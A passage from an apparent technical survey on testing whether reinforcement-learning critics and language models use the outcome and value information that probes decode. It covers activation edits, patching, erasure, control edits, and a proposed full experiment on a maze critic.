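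Of the three studies, only this one reports a result for the value output. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head chose, so the actor and critic disagreed about which move was better. The training described earlier helps explain this disagreement, because the value head learns from games that the search played, and the search explored the correct move more than any other in 99.4% of these puzzles.

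However, Sandmann and colleagues compared values after each move had been made. The value head therefore evaluated a new position, from which the network could compute the rest of the line again. The comparison doesn't show that the value for the original puzzle depended on the third move that the probe decoded from that puzzle.

### Who will own each point in Go

In Go, players surround territory on a board of 361 points, and the strong program KataGo directly outputs an expected outcome for each point. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), KataGo has a policy head that imitates its search and a value head that predicts whether it will win. It also has an ownership head, which *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses to map which player is likely to control each point, from 1 for Black to −1 for White.

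KataGo's ownership map contains information that a single value leaves out. Two positions might both give Black a 70% chance of winning, one because Black will probably capture a group in the corner and the other because Black has more territory in the centre. But the ownership head is a trained output, not a probe, and training it pushes the trunk to encode ownership. A probe that found ownership in the trunk therefore wouldn't show that predicting the winner alone requires it. The map also doesn't show how KataGo computes its value, since the value and ownership heads may rely on different activations.

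Leela Zero, another Go program, would be a better subject. To check KataGo's ownership map, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* had to estimate Leela Zero's expected ownership by playing 200 games from a position and averaging the final boards. Those averages give an outcome distribution for each point, so they could serve as probe labels. Du (2023) has already examined Leela Zero's intermediate layers through its output head but, according to Sandmann and colleagues, measured only how much the resulting predictions diverged. Probing the same layers for ownership would test whether a network trained to choose moves and predict the winner also encodes which points each player will own.

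## Whether the value is computed from what the probe finds

In mazes, Sokoban and chess, researchers edited an agent's activations and recorded which action it then chose, but not how the critic's value changed. Recording the value would be more informative than recording only whether the action changed. If the critic computes its value from the outcome the probe decodes, the experimenter can work out beforehand how much an edit should raise or lower it.

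### What counts as use

Suppose a probe decodes an outcome *z* from a hidden state *h*, and the remaining layers of the critic turn *h* into a value *f(h)*. An experimenter edits *h* so that it encodes a different outcome *z′*, keeps everything else in it the same, and leaves the observation alone. The critic uses the outcome if

$$f(h')-f(h)\approx\bar V(z')-\bar V(z)$$

where $\bar V(z)$ is the critic's own average value for unedited states that have outcome *z* and are otherwise alike. The right-hand side uses the critic's values, not the true ones, because the critic may be wrong. If it overrates distant gems and gives 0.78 at three steps and 0.9 at one step, an edit from three steps to one should add 0.12.

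The table shows what to expect from an accurate critic in a copy of the small maze that contains only the gem. The gem is three steps away, so the value starts at 0.729.

| Edit to the encoded outcome | Value afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gem at 3 steps → gem at 1 step | 0.900 | +0.171 |
| Gem at 3 steps → gem at 5 steps | 0.590 | −0.139 |
| Gem at 3 steps → coin at 3 steps | 0.656 | −0.073 |
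| Gem at 3 steps → coin at 2 steps | 0.729 | 0 |

The last edit can't show whether the critic uses the outcome, because the value should stay the same either way. Value-matched states are therefore useful for testing what a probe decodes but not what the critic uses. The edit is still a useful check for damage, since disrupting the network would probably change the value.

Dividing the measured change by the expected change gives a score near 1 if the critic fully uses what the probe finds, and near 0 if it doesn't use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar score for experiments that restore a network's behaviour, and adds that the denominator must not be too small.

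### What the last layer can show

Many critics end with a weighted sum, *V* = *w*·*h* + *b*. Moving the last hidden state by a step *s* along a direction *u* changes the value by

$$V(h+su)-V(h)=w\cdot(h+su)+b-(w\cdot h+b)=s\,(w\cdot u)$$

If *u* is orthogonal to *w*, then *w*·*u* is zero, so a step of any length along *u* leaves the value unchanged, even if a probe decodes the outcome accurately along *u*.

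A critic's last hidden state might have two numbers, where the first is the value and the second is 1 for the gem and −1 for the coin. With the object three steps away, the gem state is (0.729, 1) and the coin state is (0.656, −1). The critic outputs the first number, so *w* is (1, 0) and *b* is 0. A probe with weights (0, 1) identifies the object correctly every time. Moving the gem state by −2 along (0, 1) switches the probe's answer to the coin but changes the value by −2 × 0 = 0. If the critic used the object's identity at this point, the value would change by −0.073.

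Editing the distance in the same layer changes the value as expected, but this doesn't show that the critic computes the value from the distance. A distance probe here has to rely on the first number, which corresponds one-to-one with the distance in a maze with only a gem. To move the decoded distance from 3 to 1, the experimenter raises that number from 0.729 to 0.9. The value rises by 0.171 because the experimenter has edited the value itself.

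In the last layer, then, the weights determine the effect of every edit, so no experiment is needed to find it. With 256 activations, 255 independent directions leave the value unchanged. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such directions the null-space of the weights and define a behavioural version that covers all the layers that follow.

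Experiments are needed to tell whether the critic uses what a probe finds in an earlier layer. Suppose an earlier layer encodes the object's worth *r* and its distance *d*, and later layers compute the value as *r* × 0.9^*d*. If *r* is 1 and *d* is 3, editing *d* to 1 raises the value by 0.171, and editing *r* to 0.9 instead lowers it by 0.073. This critic uses the object's worth and distance, even if the copy of them in its last layer has no effect on the value. So an edit to the last layer that leaves the value unchanged doesn't show that the critic ignored the outcome in earlier layers.

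### Why a probe's weights can be the wrong direction

The simplest edit pushes the hidden state along the probe's weights until the probe's prediction changes, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in Sokoban. This assumes that the hidden state varies along those weights when the outcome varies, which may not be true. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their example, one sensor picks up a signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the disturbance. The best decoder subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights, although only the first picks up the signal.

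A critic can also encode the object without using it to compute the value. Suppose the first of two activations is the value plus an object signal (1 for the gem, 0 for the coin), and the second is the value alone. At the junction, the gem state is (1.729, 0.729) and the coin state is (0.729, 0.729). A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first identifies the object perfectly. But the critic outputs the second activation, so the object signal doesn't affect its output.

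The smallest edit along the probe's weights that changes its prediction from "coin" to "gem" adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 0.5 from the second, giving (1.229, 0.229). The value falls from 0.729 to 0.229, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the critic uses the object and dislikes gems. Adding the natural difference between the two states, (1, 0), changes the probe's prediction just as much but leaves the value at 0.729.

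Haufe and colleagues show how to convert a decoder's weights into the pattern with which a signal appears in the data. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply the idea inside image classifiers by computing the pattern directly from the hidden states and labels:

$$a=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

For a yes-or-no label *y*, the pattern points from the average hidden state of one class to that of the other. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial features, such as a timestamp, into images and measured how the hidden states changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and for three sets of images, the patterns matched those changes better than a linear classifier's weights did. The weights were better at telling the images apart, which is what the classifier is trained to do.

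One weakness of the pattern is that it includes everything that correlates with the label. If gems are usually nearer than coins in the training mazes, the difference between the averages encodes "nearer" as well as "gem", and adding it will raise the value even if the critic ignores the object. The experimenter can avoid this by averaging over pairs of mazes that differ only in the object.

Random edits of the same size are the usual control. In a layer of 256 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/16 with any given direction, including the one the critic uses to compute value. Random edits will therefore barely change the value, and almost any edit related to value will have a larger effect. A stricter control changes a different decoded property by a similar amount. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*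 (2026) calls for these wrong-target edits, along with random edits and runs in which the editing procedure changes nothing.

### Edits learned from natural differences

*Represented but Not Used*, a study from November 2026, compared edits along a probe's weights with edits learned from natural differences. Its agents were three language models without a trained critic. In one task, they crossed a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles. Each observation covered only the four neighbouring squares, and the prompt listed what earlier observations had revealed. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted the remaining distance after each possible move.

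| Model | Probe right, chosen move wrong | Success without edits | Success with learned edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% of states | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% of states | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% of states | 59% | 68% |

The reverse, a right move but a wrong ranking by the probe, occurred in at most 1.8% of states. In the other task, shopping on a simulated website, the probe was right and the choice wrong in about 40% to 44% of cases, and the probe was wrong and the choice right in 8% to 13%.

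The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on correct distances from 1,200 maps, while the models had no training on the task. Another probe could decode the map itself, getting 96% to 98% of squares right in two of the models. The distance probe might therefore have computed some of the rankings from the map. It ranked moves well even where an obstacle forces a detour and straight-line distance is misleading, but a probe trained on the map alone would have been a better baseline.

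The researchers then tried to change the models' choices. Their first kind of edit was the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the probe's predictions the desired values. For the second kind, they recorded hidden states for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was free or blocked, and fitted a matrix *B*:

$$B=\arg\min_{B}\ \sum_i\lVert\Delta h_i-B\,\Delta v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert^2$$

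Here $\Delta h_i$ is the difference between the two hidden states of a pair, and $\Delta v_i$ is the difference between the decoded distances. Multiplying a desired change in the distances by *B* gives the edit. Like the pattern formula, this predicts the hidden state from the label rather than the reverse.

The experiment measured how much strengthening each edit raised the log probability of the move the probe favoured, relative to the alternative. Edits along the probe's weights had little effect at their calculated size. When enlarged to the size of the learned edits, they worked in some layers but not consistently across tasks. The learned edits shifted preferences more reliably, mainly in later layers. Random edits did not consistently reproduce this effect, nor did edits from a matrix trained on scrambled pairs or from one whose entries were scrambled.

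The success rates in the table come from runs in which the probe picked a move at each step and the learned edit pushed the model towards it. Each model ran on 100 maps, so the smallest gain is six maps. The procedure also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the valid move the probe rated highest, and some of the improvement may come from that rule.

A learned edit may also encode "that way is blocked" instead of a lower value, because the paired prompts differ in an obstacle as well as in the distances it affects. The study acknowledges that changing the prompt may alter more than value information inside the model.

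All these measurements look at which move a model prefers, so they test whether a policy uses decoded distances. A critic could use the same information even where a policy doesn't. The method would be easy to extend to a critic by fitting *B* to pairs of mazes with the gem one or three steps away, applying the edit, and recording the critic's value.

### Edits in agents trained by reward

In July 2026, Allchin reported a similar experiment on the agents that learn from reward to steer a small machine by choosing its input symbols. Allchin edited the policy network's activations along the direction of a decoded machine state and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one that suits the new state.

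In seven policies that had also been trained to predict the machine's state, the edits produced the predicted symbol in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. This shows that the actor used its representation of the state, but the conditions were favourable because the extra training had pushed the network to represent the state explicitly.

Agents trained on reward alone gave mixed results. In one task, they earn a reward if the last three symbols are 1, 0, 1. A probe could decode the machine's state well, yet the agents earned far less than they could have. Across five training runs, the edits produced the predicted symbol in 4% to 47% of cases, while random edits did so in 4% to 7%. The edits did better than random edits in three runs but not in the other two. The same task and training method can therefore produce an agent that uses the decoded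 state or one that shows no sign of using it, and testing a single run could have supported either conclusion.

These machines would suit a test on a critic, because the correct value of every state is known. Suppose one symbol remains, and the agent has an even chance of getting to choose it. If the last two symbols were 1 and 0, a 1 completes the sequence. The agent succeeds whenever it gets to choose and half the time otherwise, so the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the last symbol was a 1, no single symbol can complete the sequence, and the value is 0. Editing the encoded state from the second case to the first should therefore raise an accurate critic's estimate by 0.75. Allchin trained these agents with PPO, which requires a critic, but reports only the effects on actions.

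### Erasing information

An experimenter can also remove the information about the outcome, rather than replace one outcome with another, and see what the network can no longer do. Amnesic probing, LEACE and several other methods remove whatever a linear probe could decode. Suppose the gem is one step away in half of the mazes and three steps away in the rest, so the critic's values are 0.9 and 0.729. Without any information about distance, the best the critic could do is output their average, 0.8145, in both cases. Erasing the distance would then lower the first value and raise the second by 0.0855. Because the average change is zero, the experimenter needs to check whether the value still differs between near and distant gems.

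The erasure may also be incomplete or remove too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes checking for both problems with a separately trained probe. An erasure is complete if this probe then gives every possible outcome the same probability, and selective if predictions about other properties stay the same. The two goals conflict to some extent. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that stronger edits may change the target more completely but also do more damage to other properties, in which case nobody can tell whether the intended change or the damage altered the network's behaviour.

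*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, February 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether the value is computed from what the probe finds. Xu and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a language model would solve a problem correctly. They ranked the entries of the hidden state, which they call neurons, by the size of the probe's weights on them. The probe could still predict success from fewer than 1% of the neurons, which they named "value neurons". They then set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and tested the model on 500 mathematics problems, on which its normal accuracy was 75.2%.

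| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons | Neurons from a next-word probe | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

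The experiment measured accuracy, not value, and the model has no critic whose output could be recorded. If zeroing had removed only an estimate of success, one might expect the model to get worse at judging its chances of success. Instead, zeroing in layer 5 left it able to solve hardly any problems, which looks more like general damage to its reasoning. The factual questions don't rule this out, because they were tried only for layer 2 and need fewer steps of reasoning.

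The size of the edit is another possible explanation. Some entries of a language model's hidden state are far larger than the rest, so zeroing one of them changes the state much more than zeroing a typical random entry. Xu and colleagues mention that these large entries may overlap with the value neurons, and describe their evidence as preliminary. Random edits should therefore match the value-neuron edits in the total size of the change as well as the number of neurons.

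Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, went further and measured what happened to value-like quantities inside the model. They had Llama 3 70B choose left or right twice per round to earn points, with its earlier rounds in the prompt, and compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates the value of each action by a fraction α of the temporal-difference error:

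$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

The error is positive when things turn out better than expected. The researchers looked for it by training sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The best match was a feature in block 34 of the model's 80 blocks. The feature's activity correlated with the error at 0.58.

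Setting this one feature to zero before each choice made the model earn significantly fewer points and behave less like Q-learning. As a control, zeroing the feature in the same block with the lowest correlation did not make the model behave less like Q-learning. Multiplying the error feature by −10 made later features correlate less with both the Q-values and the errors.

In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5 × 5 grid. Zeroing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions worse, while zeroing control features had little effect.

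Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a test of value, because the edit changed internal quantities that resemble value. But the lower correlation shows only that the later features tracked Q-values less well, which a general disturbance could also cause, especially when a feature is multiplied by −10. The update rule gives a more exact prediction. With α = 0.1, raising the error after "left" by 5 points should raise the later value of "left" by 0.5 and leave "right" unchanged. Demircan and colleagues did not test for changes of a specific size, and this model, too, has no trained critic.

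### Swaps, unnatural states and redundant copies

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method that overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The method needs no probe weights, and it inserts only values that the network itself produced. For a critic, one would copy activations from a run on a maze where the gem is one step away into a run where it is three steps away.

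Copying a whole layer is uninformative, because if everything after the layer depends only on that layer, the value will become 0.9 whatever the layer encodes. The experimenter has to copy only the part thought to encode the outcome, as Mini and colleagues did with the eleven cheese channels of their maze agent.

Distributed alignment search learns which directions to copy by training them until the swap produces the intended output. In a critic, this can easily succeed without finding the expected outcome, because the search only needs a direction that raises the value to, say, a target of 0.9. In the last layer, it would find *w*. The directions should therefore come from the decoded outcome or from natural differences, and the critic's value should be used only as the test.

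Partial swaps also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues give a simple example with two activations, where the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common kinds of edit regularly moved language models' hidden states away from their natural distribution.

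Such a move is harmless if later layers ignore the directions it lies in, but harmful if it activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The edit may then produce the expected answer through that pathway rather than through the network's usual computation.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect when an edit to a model's hidden state works through a normally inactive pathway. They planted extra pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then made about 1.4 million edits. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful edits depended on them. The distance between an edited state and the nearest natural one did not identify these edits. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be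 closer to natural states than those that didn't.

Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version of the test raised the score in most cases, but not reliably.

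The search method was the most vulnerable to the planted pathways. In the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successful edits worked mainly through the more visible kinds when these were present. Unmodified models were less concerning. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one task, but only when the researchers barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer.

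For a critic, the later-layer test would use natural states whose value is close to the value after the edit. If an edit raises the value by 0.17, but by only 0.02 when later activations are held within their natural ranges, most of the effect came from activity that such states don't normally produce. A critic's value also gives some protection against accidental pathways that a choice between two words doesn't. Such a pathway may well push the value up, but it is less likely to add 0.171 for one edit and subtract 0.139 for another.

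Redundant copies can cause the opposite error of missing an outcome that the critic does use. Suppose the critic stores the gem's distance twice and averages the copies. Changing one copy from 3 to 1 gives an average of 2 and a value of 0.81, a rise of 0.081 instead of 0.171. If the later layers use only the other copy, the value doesn't change. Arghal and colleagues likewise saw no effect when they copied activations into only one layer of a language model. A recurrent critic can also recompute the distance from the unedited observation on the next pass. The remedy is to edit every copy that probes can find and to repeat the edit on each pass.

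### A full test of a critic

A complete experiment would combine these checks:

1. Freeze an agent whose critic is accurate enough to give clearly different values to different outcomes. The critic may share a trunk with the actor, since the experiment measures the value itself.
2. Fit probes for the outcome at every layer, and keep those that beat the input and value-only baselines on new levels and in value-matched states.
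3. Change the real input, for instance by moving the gem from three steps away to one, and record how the critic's value responds. These responses are the expected changes.
4. Build the edits from pairs of states that differ only in the outcome, without using the critic's value to choose their direction or size.
5. Confirm with a second probe that each edit changes the encoded outcome and leaves other information, such as the position of the walls, as it was.
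6. Apply the edits on new levels with the observation unchanged, to every known copy, and record the value. Include edits that should raise it, lower it and leave it alone.
7. Repeat with random edits of equal size, edits to other properties, and a run of the procedure that changes nothing.
8. Limit the later layers to their natural ranges and see how much of the effect remains.
9. Repeat on several separately trained agents.

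The researcher can then compare all the measured changes with the expected ones by fitting a line through the origin. Suppose the four edits in the first table should change the value by +0.171, −0.139, −0.073 and 0, and the measured changes are +0.12, −0.10, −0.05 and +0.01. The slope is 0.71, so the edits have about 70% of the expected effect. The effect might fall short because the critic also uses a copy of the outcome that wasn't edited, or because the edit was incomplete. A slope near zero would be evidence against the critic using the encoded outcome to compute the value, but only if step 5 had shown that the edits changed that outcome.

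No published study appears to have run this experiment. In Crafter, Naderi and colleagues did something close to the third step, but none of the steps that involve hidden states. Taufeeque and colleagues edited planned routes in Sokoban, and to run the experiment they would only have had to record the value output after each edit.
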